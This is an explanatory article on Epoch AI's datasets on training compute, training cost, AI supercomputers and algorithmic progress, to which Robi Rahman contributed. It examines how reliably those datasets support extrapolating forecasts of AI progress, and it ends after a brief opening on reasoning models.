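# Robi Rahman's Epoch AI datasets and what they imply for forecasts of AI progress

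## Robi Rahman's work and what the datasets record

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute, founded in 2021, that compiles public data on the computing power used to train AI models, the cost of training, the chips used and the models' performance. Robi Rahman is a data scientist who helped build several of these datasets. Forecasters extrapolate from them, usually with the same argument. The computing power used in training has grown at a fairly steady rate for more than a decade, and models trained with more of it have generally been better, so a forecaster who expects the growth to continue can estimate how capable the models of a later year will be. The reliability of that argument depends first on which models Epoch counted and how it arrived at figures that many developers do not publish.

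The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a model's final training run. It excludes earlier experiments and the computing used to answer users afterwards.

Rahman is now a Senior Data Scientist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. According to his MIRI staff page, *Robi Rahman*, he worked on Epoch's databases of machine-learning hardware, GPU clusters (large groups of AI chips) and AI models. The page also says that he contributed to the AI Index, Stanford University's yearly statistical report on the field, and has a master's degree in data science from Harvard. Four of the projects he worked on are relevant to forecasting. Rahman, Owen and You (2024) catalogued the models that had passed a fixed threshold of training compute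 in *Tracking large-scale AI models*. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. A larger team that included Rahman measured algorithmic progress in language models (2024). Epoch AI's *All articles* page summarizes the gains they found as equal to a doubling of computing power every 5 to 14 months. Rahman also wrote *Trends in AI supercomputers* (2025) with Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders and Lennart Heim, on the growth of the clusters that train and run AI models.

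He has published less as sole author. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, measured a trend in hardware. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, argues that rules that rely on detecting large computing clusters must also be able to catch developers who spread their training over scattered hardware. Neither work is a forecast of AI timelines, and the timelines other people have drawn from Epoch's data are their own conclusions.

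### Why Epoch tracks training compute

In a 2024 analysis of compute trends, for which Rahman and Josh You led the data collection, Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to increases in scale. It also called compute the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain reports that accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, rises by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute once models are past 10^24 FLOP. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, the gain is about 17 points, though the data are much noisier.

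Compute is also a convenient measure for comparing AI models. An image classifier from 2012 and a chatbot from 2024 have no benchmark in common, but an outsider can often work out how many operations it took to train each one. Lawmakers have found compute convenient too, and have written compute thresholds into rules for AI.

### Which models count

Epoch's database held 3,545 models in June 2026, the earliest from 1950. Most published growth rates are based on a subset of the database, and the subsets differ in important ways.

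A notable model is one that meets any of several tests. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, as they stood in June 2026, more than 5,000 citations are enough, and so are a million monthly users, a state-of-the-art result on a recognized benchmark, or historical importance. A training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars also qualifies a model, unless 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far is higher, in which case that is the bar. Staff can admit other models at their discretion. (The citation bar used to be 1,000, and Epoch AI still gave that figure on the database's home page in July 2026.)

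Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one that was among the ten most compute-intensive at its release, though as recently as January 2025 it used the top five. A large-scale model is one trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. This cutoff is fixed, while frontier models use increasing amounts of compute. In 2017 only two models had crossed the threshold, both DeepMind programs that played Go, and by the spring of 2024 at least 81 had.

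The table gives the growth rates that Epoch AI found in these samples up to May 2024.

| Sample | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models | from 2010 | 4.1x (3.7–4.6) |
| Frontier models (top 10) | from 2010 | 5.3x (4.9–5.7) |
| Frontier models (top 10), without the two AlphaGo programs | after 2018 | 4.2x (3.6–4.9) |
| Frontier models (top 10), with the two AlphaGo programs | after 2018 | 3.3x (2.8–4.1) |
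| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5x (7.4–12.2) |
| Top 10 language models | after mid-2020 | 5.0x (3.1–7.3) |

Later figures are close to these. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gave growth of 4.4x a year for notable models since 2010. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave roughly 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020, with an interval of 4x to 6x.

The 9.5x annual growth for notable language models is the outlier. Epoch attributes this to language models starting small and spending several years catching up with the largest systems in other fields, which they matched around the time of GPT-3 in 2020. After that, they could grow only as fast as the frontier. A forecaster who treated 9.5x as a lasting trend would greatly overestimate future compute, because the differences compound. Over five years, compute grows by a factor of about 1,600 at 4.4x a year,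 3,100 at 5x, and 77,000 at 9.5x.

The growth rate hardly changed when Epoch AI defined the frontier as the top 5, 10 or 15 models. Two Go programs from 2017 make more difference. Including them lowers the later frontier rate from 4.2x to 3.3x, because they used far more compute than other models of the time and so raise the starting point of the fit. Epoch excludes them because most of their compute went into simulating games, which seems reasonable but is a judgment call.

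The cost test for notability may steepen the trend among notable models a little, because it admits models for using a lot of compute and hardly any model from 2010 could have passed it. The effect is probably small. Epoch added the test between its 2024 and 2025 definitions, and the newer rate of 4.4x falls inside the interval around the older one.

Coverage is also uneven. It is best for language and vision models since 2018 and sparse before 2010, with only 215 models from that period. Epoch AI usually adds prominent releases within days but sometimes takes months to add obscure ones. It warns that, for thresholds well below the frontier, the true number of published models could easily be four times its projections, which cover only notable models. These gaps matter more for counting models than for fitting a trend to the largest ones.

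### How Epoch estimates training compute

Some developers publish how much compute they used to train a model, as Inflection AI did for Inflection-2 (10^25 FLOP). When a developer doesn't, someone at Epoch estimates the figure using methods that Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes in detail.

The preferred method is to count operations from the design of the model and the amount of data. A language model has parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as many operations again. The total is six per parameter per token:

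training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. For models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.

When a developer discloses its hardware but not its model's design, Epoch estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chip's peak speed, and utilization, the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. Utilization is typically 30 to 50% in large training runs because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another. OpenAI said that iGPT-L, a version of its image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train, equivalent to one V100 chip running for 2,500 days. A V100 can perform 125 trillion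 operations a second in the number format that Epoch assumed. At 30% utilization, 2,500 V100-days comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

The arithmetic for estimating training compute is simple, and the error comes from the assumptions. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model for a week on one V100 GPU but didn't say which number format they used, and the estimate could vary by a factor of four depending on the format. For GPT-4, Epoch AI had only secondhand reports of the hardware and the duration, from which it estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had only Anthropic's remark that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, from which it estimated a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

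The remaining method estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Epoch takes models whose compute it knows, plots their scores on a benchmark against that compute, and fits an S-shaped curve. It then finds the point on the curve that matches the score of the model whose compute is undisclosed and reads off the compute. It repeats this for every available benchmark and takes the median estimate. To check the method, Epoch hid the true figure for several models in turn and estimated it from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with a true figure of 3.8 × 10^25, while the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

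A miss of that kind is expected for a model with unusually efficient algorithms. The curve reflects models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, so if a developer gets more out of each operation, the estimate of how many operations it used will be too high. For the same reason, these estimates are of little use for measuring algorithmic progress.

Compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores are useless as evidence that compute predicts capability. Suppose a model scores 60% on a test and the fitted curve reaches 60% at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch enters 2 × 10^25 in the database. Anyone who later plots the model's score against its compute will find it on or near the curve, however much compute the developer actually used, because the estimate came from that curve. Epoch tells users to leave such estimates out of any analysis of benchmarks against compute, and the database has a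 field that lets them do so. This excludes models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the analysis has to rely on developers who publish more.

Comparing compute with capability is circular if the compute figure was itself estimated from benchmark scores, and a better measure of capability does not fix this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale without assuming any relation between compute and performance, but a compute figure estimated from benchmark scores would still rely on such a relation.

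Epoch labels each record to show how far off it might be. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31, each as a 90% interval. If frontier compute grows 4x to 5x a year, a factor of 3 equals about eight or nine months of growth, a factor of 10 about a year and a half, and a factor of 31 more than two years. Random errors of this size largely average out in a growth rate fitted over a decade and hundreds of models, but not when the question concerns one model, such as whether it crossed a legal threshold. They also don't average out if the doubtful records cluster at the recent end of the trend, as they do in Epoch's data.

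### What developers do not disclose

The gap was already wide when Rahman and colleagues published their list in April 2024. They went through benchmark leaderboards, checked models with at least a billion parameters on the repositories Papers With Code and Hugging Face, and ran news searches in 15 languages other than English. The Chinese searches turned up the most unfamiliar models. The team confirmed 81 models above 10^23 FLOP and listed another 86 that might have been above it but had too little information available to tell. The second list included only models from 2022 or later with no known compute figure. The team dropped small models and fine-tuned versions of others, then inspected the rest by hand.

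Claude 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora were among the models without a compute figure. Secrecy also varies across the field. Including the unconfirmed models moves Anthropic and Alibaba up the ranking of developers and gives image, video and robotics systems a larger share. The team could not assess models that companies had built but never announced. It urged developers to report their compute.

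An Epoch AI list that runs to mid-2025 has 33 models that Epoch believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Only nine have a high-precision estimate. These are from Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Inflection AI and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei, and none is from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Sixteen more have a rougher estimate, including Claude Opus 4, which is listed at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

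The other eight are GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sora, and Google's video models Veo 2 and Veo 3. They have no numerical estimate, but Epoch includes them because they perform well and their developers own enough chips. Another 22 models may belong on the list.

Benchmark scores, the last resort for estimating training compute, could not fill these gaps, and this method failed when developers were disclosing the least. o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro do extra computing while they answer, which raises their scores without any change in training compute, so the old curves no longer apply. Gemini 2.0 Pro came out later than the models used to fit the curves, and better algorithms would have made its training compute look larger than it was.

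In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of xAI's Grok 4, a July 2025 model, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year, some developer would by then have trained a model with roughly 3 × 10^27 FLOP. A developer may have done so without disclosing it. Growth in the final training run may also have slowed, or companies may now be using more of their chips for other purposes. Without figures from the developers, researchers cannot determine which explanation is right from Epoch's model records.

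## Extrapolating computing power, cost and electricity use

Forecasts based on Epoch's data assume that training compute will keep growing at roughly its past rate, about 5x a year for frontier language models. Developers achieved that growth by spending more money, buying more and faster chips, using more electricity and training for longer. Rahman and his co-authors measured several of these inputs in one study of costs and another of supercomputers, and projected the trends forward in both. Some of the projected dates have passed, so those projections can be compared with what companies built.

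### The cost of a training run

Cottier and colleagues began with 276 notable models from October 2015 to the end of 2023 and kept the 41 that counted as frontier models under the top-10 definition. For each, they estimated the amortized cost of the final training run, which is the share of the hardware's value that the run used up, and added the cost of electricity.

Chips lose value mainly because better ones come out. The team therefore took its depreciation rate from the improvement in GPU performance per dollar, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves a chip with about 72% of its value after one year. The calculation is then roughly:

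hardware cost of the run ≈ value per chip at the start × number of chips × years of training × 0.32

The 0.32 is the same depreciation rate in continuous form (0.14 × ln 10). The value per chip includes a share of the servers and networking. A new $300 million cluster that trains a model for three months adds about $24 million to the model's cost.

This method produced the growth rate of 2.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. Cloud rental prices gave nearly the same growth rate, 2.5x, although the individual costs were about twice as high. Excluding models trained on Google's TPUs made more difference, raising growth to about 3x a year. Google doesn't sell TPUs, so the team had to assume a price of around $5,000 a chip, between the estimated cost of making one and the price of a comparable GPU.

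GPT-4, released in March 2023, had the highest cost in the sample, at $40 million. Growth of 2.4x a year would multiply that by 28 in the 3.8 years to the start of 2027, giving $1.1 billion, so the paper projects a run of about $1 billion by then. Small differences in the growth rate compound over that time, and the two ends of the rate's interval give roughly $560 million and $2.3 billion.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, now estimates that training costs grow 3.5x a year. From the same starting point, that rate gives a cost of $4.7 billion. The rate is consistent with Epoch's other current figures. If compute grows 5x a year and chips' performance per dollar improves 1.49x a year, costs grow about 3.4x a year.

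Actual costs so far may lie between the two trends. Grok 4, which had the largest training run known to Epoch, used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4 and came out 2.3 years later. If computing per dollar improved by 35 to 49% a year over that period, the run cost very roughly $380 million to $480 million. The 2.4x trend would have reached $305 million by then, and the 3.5x trend $730 million.

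These figures are far below the price of the hardware. The cluster that trained GPT-4 cost about $800 million to acquire, twenty times the amortized cost, because most of its value remained after the run. The amortized cost better reflects the economics of training a model, but a newcomer would need enough capital to buy the hardware. At the same ratio, a $1 billion run would need $20 billion of hardware, though longer runs lower the ratio.

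The $40 million also leaves out experiments, failed attempts and salaries. Cottier and colleagues estimate the hardware cost of GPT-4's whole development at about $90 million. For the four models they studied in this detail, research staff pay, including equity, made up 29 to 49% of the total development cost.

### The growth of AI supercomputers

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 systems that started up between 2019 and early 2025. To qualify, a system had to be on a single campus, use chips suited to AI training and have at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. They searched news reports, company announcements and existing lists, then checked the candidates by hand.

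The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes 43% of Meta's capacity, less than 4% of Google's TPUs and nothing from Apple. The growth rates are based on the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating, so omitting slower systems has little effect on them, but omitting a few top-ten systems could change the trend.

The team projected the trends by applying the historical growth rates to xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the leading system as of March 2025.

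| | Growth per year (90% interval) | Colossus, March 2025 | Projection for June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance (16-bit) | 2.5x (2.4–2.7) | 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s |
| AI chips | 1.6x (1.5–1.8) | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Power | 2.0x (1.6–2.2) | 300 MW | 9 GW |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | 1.9x (1.8–2.1) | $7 billion | $200 billion |

The power projection is sensitive to rounding. Pilz and colleagues also report that power doubles every 13 months, which would take 300 MW to just under 9 GW by June 2030. Doubling every 12 months would give about 11 GW.

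Training compute has grown 4x to 5x a year, while system performance has grown only 2.5x. Company-owned systems grew faster than those of governments and universities, which explains part of the gap. Chips also gained speed by moving to less precise number formats. Measured in each system's fastest format, the performance of leading company systems grew 3.0x a year. Training runs also became 1.4x longer each year, and together these rates allow training compute to grow 4.2x a year.

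Developers also had spare capacity throughout the period, because companies' largest systems had about ten times the performance that the largest known training runs needed.

### How the projections have fared

By mid-June 2026, Colossus 2, a newer Memphis site built by xAI (now part of SpaceX), had passed every figure in the paper's projections for that month. The site's numbers below come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), which relies on satellite images and company filings.

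| | Projection for June 2026 | Colossus 2, mid-June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 500,000 | 1.1 million |
| AI chips | 300,000 | about 440,000 |
| Power | 600 MW | 946 MW, computing equipment only |
| Cost | $14 billion, hardware only | $35.8 billion, capital cost |

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The projection column uses 16-bit speed to calculate it, while the figures from Epoch's data center records are based on 8-bit speed. The choice makes no difference for Colossus 2, because its B200 and B300 chips, like the H100, run twice as fast in 8-bit format as in 16-bit.

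The other rows need adjustment. The projected 600 MW includes cooling and other overhead. Adding overhead to Colossus 2's power, using Epoch's usual multipliers of 1.2 to 1.4, gives 1.1 to 1.3 GW, about twice the projection. Pilz and colleagues cite a building cost of $11.7 million per megawatt. If the capital cost includes the building at that rate, about $25 billion remains for hardware.

Rounding explains a little of the gap, since growth of 2.5x a year from March 2025 would actually have reached about 630,000 H100-equivalents by June 2026. Most of the gap comes from faster growth. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing power at a single site had grown 3.3x a year since August 2024. The estimate is based on only ten record-holders, and when Epoch simulated errors in the data, the rate ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x.

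By November, Colossus 2 had reached about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, a level that the 2025 trend reaches only around the middle of 2027. This lead over the trend may not last, because Epoch expects no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. It then expects two sites of about 3.5 million H100-equivalents around the end of that year. The paper's projection for June 2028 is 3 million.

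Training runs have kept up with projections less well than data centers have. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues wrote that the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP that year if training compute kept growing 4x annually. The first model known to have passed it was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, so the projection was early by weeks or months. Assuming the same growth, they expected the top models of 2026 to be more than 1,000 times larger than models at 10^24 FLOP, or above 10^27 FLOP. Grok 4 used only half that much.

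A shortage of hardware is unlikely to be the reason. At its November size and 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, Colossus 2 could complete a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP in about two months. Fivefold annual growth would have reached that size by September. But SpaceX shares the site with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, and developers need chips for much besides their largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, and that in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments instead of final training runs. OpenAI also used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Growth in data centers is therefore weaker evidence of growth in the largest training run than it was when Pilz and colleagues compared the two.

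### Money, power and construction time

Cost does not yet prevent a larger training run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and its spending was growing 4x a year. The higher of the projected costs for a training run at the start of 2027 is $4.7 billion, about an eighth of a year's spending at the third-quarter rate.

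The industry's total spending is a more serious concern. In June 2026, Epoch expected the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. The companies as a group would then have to draw on savings or outside finance to keep building. However, an August analysis listed on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page concluded from Anthropic's case that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

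Pilz and colleagues thought electricity was the most likely constraint. Nine gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors, more than any industrial site had drawn. When they wrote, they knew of no data center campus above 1 GW. Epoch now lists two whose computing equipment alone exceeds that, Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW and Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, at 1,037 MW. The single-site power record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, faster than the 13-month doubling time in the 2025 paper.

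Companies have found ways around slow grid connections. xAI installed gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. Even so, the largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028. That would meet the 2 GW that the 2025 projection requires in June 2028, but the projection requires 5 GW a year later and 9 GW in 2030. The 2030 figure equals 44% of the combined current capacity of the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks.

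A developer could avoid needing a 9 GW site by spreading a training run over several smaller ones. Google reportedly did this for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. In June 2026, Epoch still described clusters that join several campuses as uncommon and demonstrated only below frontier scale. If the practice spreads, a company's total capacity will matter more than its largest site. OpenAI's total grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. It internally forecasts a total in the low double digits of gigawatts for 2027, so one company could have the projected 9 GW well before 2030, though not all of it would be available for a single run.

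Construction time makes the near future easier to predict. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data center takes about 2.1 years to build, counting from the first visible land clearing or construction to the first evidence that the whole facility can draw 1 GW. The dates are approximate because permits and clear satellite images appear irregularly. Colossus 2 took under 16 months. Still, most of the very large sites that could open by early 2028 are already visible from above, so a forecaster can count them instead of extrapolating, though there is far less to count for 2030.

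### Training time and the supply of chips

Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but lengthening them further has an economic limit. Epoch AI found that training durations for frontier language models released since 2020 have grown 1.4x per year (90% interval 1.3x to 1.5x), based on 38 models with known or estimated durations. A developer that starts a very long run is committed to the chips and algorithms available at the start, so a rival that starts later with better ones may finish on the same day with a better model.

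If a training run lasts T years and must end on a fixed date, and chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, the value of the run is proportional to T × e^(−gT). Each extra month adds training time but moves the start back to when the technology was worse. The value is highest at T = 1/g, which sets the limit on useful run length. Epoch assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35x, or 4.05x together. So g is ln 4.05, or about 1.4, and the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

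Epoch's interval for the limit on training run length is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. On the current trend, run lengths reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If they then stop growing and nothing else changes, growth in training compute falls from 5x to about 3.6x a year. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

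That would increase the pressure on chip supply. The industry could supply one cluster of 2 million chips. Pilz and colleagues calculated that it would take between 1% and 27% of the world's production in 2030, and Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. The difficulty is that growth in the computing capacity of newly sold chips has slowed, from roughly 6x in 2023 to about 2.5x a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant.

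If the largest training run grows 5x a year and new capacity grows 2.5x, the run's share of that capacity doubles every year. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and at 40% of peak speed these could perform about 2.5 × 10^29 FLOP in a year. A run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP would take only about 1% of that. If the share doubled every year, it would reach 100% after six or seven years, so limited capacity would not make the present trend impossible until the early 2030s.

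The practical limit should come sooner, because no developer controls all the chips or can use all of its own chips for one run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five.

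From then on, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's supply. To keep it growing 4x a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which Epoch considers feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth. Even if spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would still grow for years, and developers could keep training better models with the compute they had.

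## Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Developers can train better models with the same computing power because training methods improve. Forecasters build on this with a second premise, that better algorithms multiply the value of each FLOP at a steady rate. They measure algorithmic progress as the fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If this year's methods match last year's results with a third of the compute, algorithms have improved threefold. Forecasters then combine algorithms and hardware into one quantity:

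effective compute = training compute × efficiency gained since a reference year

If training compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, effective compute grows 15x a year. The figure of about 3x comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which Rahman co-wrote.

### Estimating the rate from 231 language models

Ho and colleagues started from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues had published in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law. It predicts a language model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token of a text:

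L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and dataset became. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow, at rates set by α and β.

To represent better algorithms, the team replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow every year even if the real ones don't:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

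Y is the model's publication date, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly rates of progress. Because training compute is about 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b for a given amount of physical compute. It therefore doubles every ln 2 / (a + b) years, and the compute needed to reach a given loss halves over the same period.

The team gathered results for more than 400 models on three standard text collections, WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank. Most results came from about 200 papers, and the team evaluated 25 models itself. About 231 models from 2012 to 2023 had all the information needed for the fit. The team tried around 90 versions of the equation, testing each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. The preferred version omits E, which the team could not estimate reliably from the data, and has an R² of about 0.91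 on the held-out models.

In this version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Because the rate compounds, the two ends of that interval imply increasingly different compute requirements over time.

| Halving time | Gain per year | Gain over nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 6.3x | 17 million x |
| 8.4 months | 2.7x | 7,400x |
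| 14.3 months | 1.8x | 190x |

The paper's own total for 2014 to 2023 is 22,000x, three times the middle figure. It is based on a shorter halving time of 7.8 months, the median across the ten versions of the equation that predicted best. Over exactly nine years, this gives about 15,000x, so shortening the halving time by 18 days doubles the total. Reaching 22,000x takes about 9.4 years, so the calculation probably covers slightly more than nine.

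Ho and colleagues combine the 22,000x algorithmic gain with growth of about a millionfold in physical compute, which makes effective compute 22 billion times larger. Physical compute accounts for 58% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. They also divided up the improvement in predictions using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. By this method, compute scaling explains 60 to 95% of the gains, depending on which models are compared, and 81% of the gains between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3.

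The paper also estimates the benefit of the Transformer, the 2017 design on which most later language models are based. Matching that benefit by increasing training compute would take 7.2 times as much compute, with an interval of 3.3x to 45.7x. This factor, called the compute-equivalent gain, corresponds to nearly two years of algorithmic progress.

Ho and colleagues were cautious about the 22,000x total gain. Their data don't directly show a gain of even 10,000x. They warned that some innovations help only in large models, while others stop helping as models grow. The total is therefore weak evidence that a very small model with every modern technique could match a much larger old one.

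### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that caveat experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which they have since revised. They trained small Transformers, changing components such as the optimizer or the normalization method, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes improved efficiency by less than 2x. A modern Transformer was 7.9x as efficient as an LSTM, the recurrent design that Transformers replaced, but multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7x. Published estimates for three things the team didn't test (better data, better tokenizers and models that activate only some of their parameters) raise the total to about 76x. The 22,000x figure is still about 290 times larger.

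To see whether scale could explain the gap, the team trained Transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 million to 20.5 million. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9x at an easy loss target to 29x at a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the team's figure for 2023 training runs, gives a 352x gain from switching from LSTMs to early Transformers. Dividing compute between parameters and data by the Chinchilla law, instead of an earlier rule that favored parameters, gives a further 3.7x gain. All the changes together multiply to about 3,360x, and these two account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

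If this is right, much of the measured progress came from using two innovations in larger training runs, where they help more. The measured rate also depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. A series of growing Transformers that activate only some of their parameters improves by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs. The same series has a constant 2x advantage over ordinary Transformers, so its measured rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

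The weak point of the 352x figure is its extrapolation. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Anson Ho, the LSTM runs in the first version of the study used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the figure extends the trend by about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues vary the difference between the two scaling exponents by 25%, scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain, but the exact multipliers are sensitive to that difference. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap.

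The two studies' estimates of the overall rate are closer than their totals suggest. The 3,360x gain covers 2012 to 2023, or about 2.1x a year. That is a halving time of about 11 months, which is within Ho and colleagues' interval. The more important disagreement is over whether the rate would hold if training runs stopped growing.

### Selection bias

Another problem is that Ho and colleagues model all developers as having equally good algorithms at any one time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers differ and may choose how much data or compute to use after seeing how well their algorithms work. If developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the estimate of algorithmic progress will be too low, because some of the algorithms' benefit is counted as a benefit of data. If good algorithms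 lead developers to use less data, the estimate will be too high. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year is estimated as 16.5% when the correlation between algorithm quality and data is 0.5, and as 93% when it is −0.5.

Whitfill has one piece of evidence that the estimated rate of progress is too high. In controlled experiments, β, the exponent on data, was about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. Because the rate of progress is a yearly improvement divided by β, a β nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. Correcting the whole estimate this way would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years and cut the nine-year gain from 7,400x to less than 3x.

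A correction that large is hard to reconcile with the 7.9x that Gundlach and colleagues measured in tiny models. Whitfill presents the correction only as a first pass, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. Still, Anson Ho has since conceded that the assumption of equal algorithms is false, and a smaller bias in either direction remains possible.

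### What happens if compute growth slows

If algorithms improve at a steady rate, they would keep improving at about 2.7x a year even if training runs stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two interpretations of the evidence that algorithmic gains depend on scale, with different implications for a slowdown in the growth of training runs.

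On one reading, new algorithms are useful only to developers with enough compute to exploit them. The usual formula makes capability proportional to A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Cunningham and colleagues replace it, as an extreme case, with min(A, T) × T. Suppose A and T are both 1,000, compute stops growing, and A then quadruples. Under the usual formula, capability rises from 1 million to 4 million, but under the alternative it stays at 1 million. If the alternative is right, a forecast that assumes slower compute growth but unchanged gains from algorithms would be too high, because those gains would stall too.

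On the other reading, researchers found algorithms suited to large training runs because their runs were getting larger. If compute stayed scarce, they would have reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Algorithmic progress could then continue, but its past rate would be a poor guide to its future rate, because researchers would be working on a different problem.

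Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence against the usual formula conclusive, but that seems too strong a conclusion to draw from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters. They also report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. Gains that large at GPT-2's modest level of performance would be surprising if new algorithms helped only the largest training runs.

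### Reasoning models and GPT-5

Ho and colleagues measured progress only in pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. They left out post-training, which trains the model further, for example by rewarding correct answers. This omission mattered less when most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering. Post-training has since become a major source of new capability.

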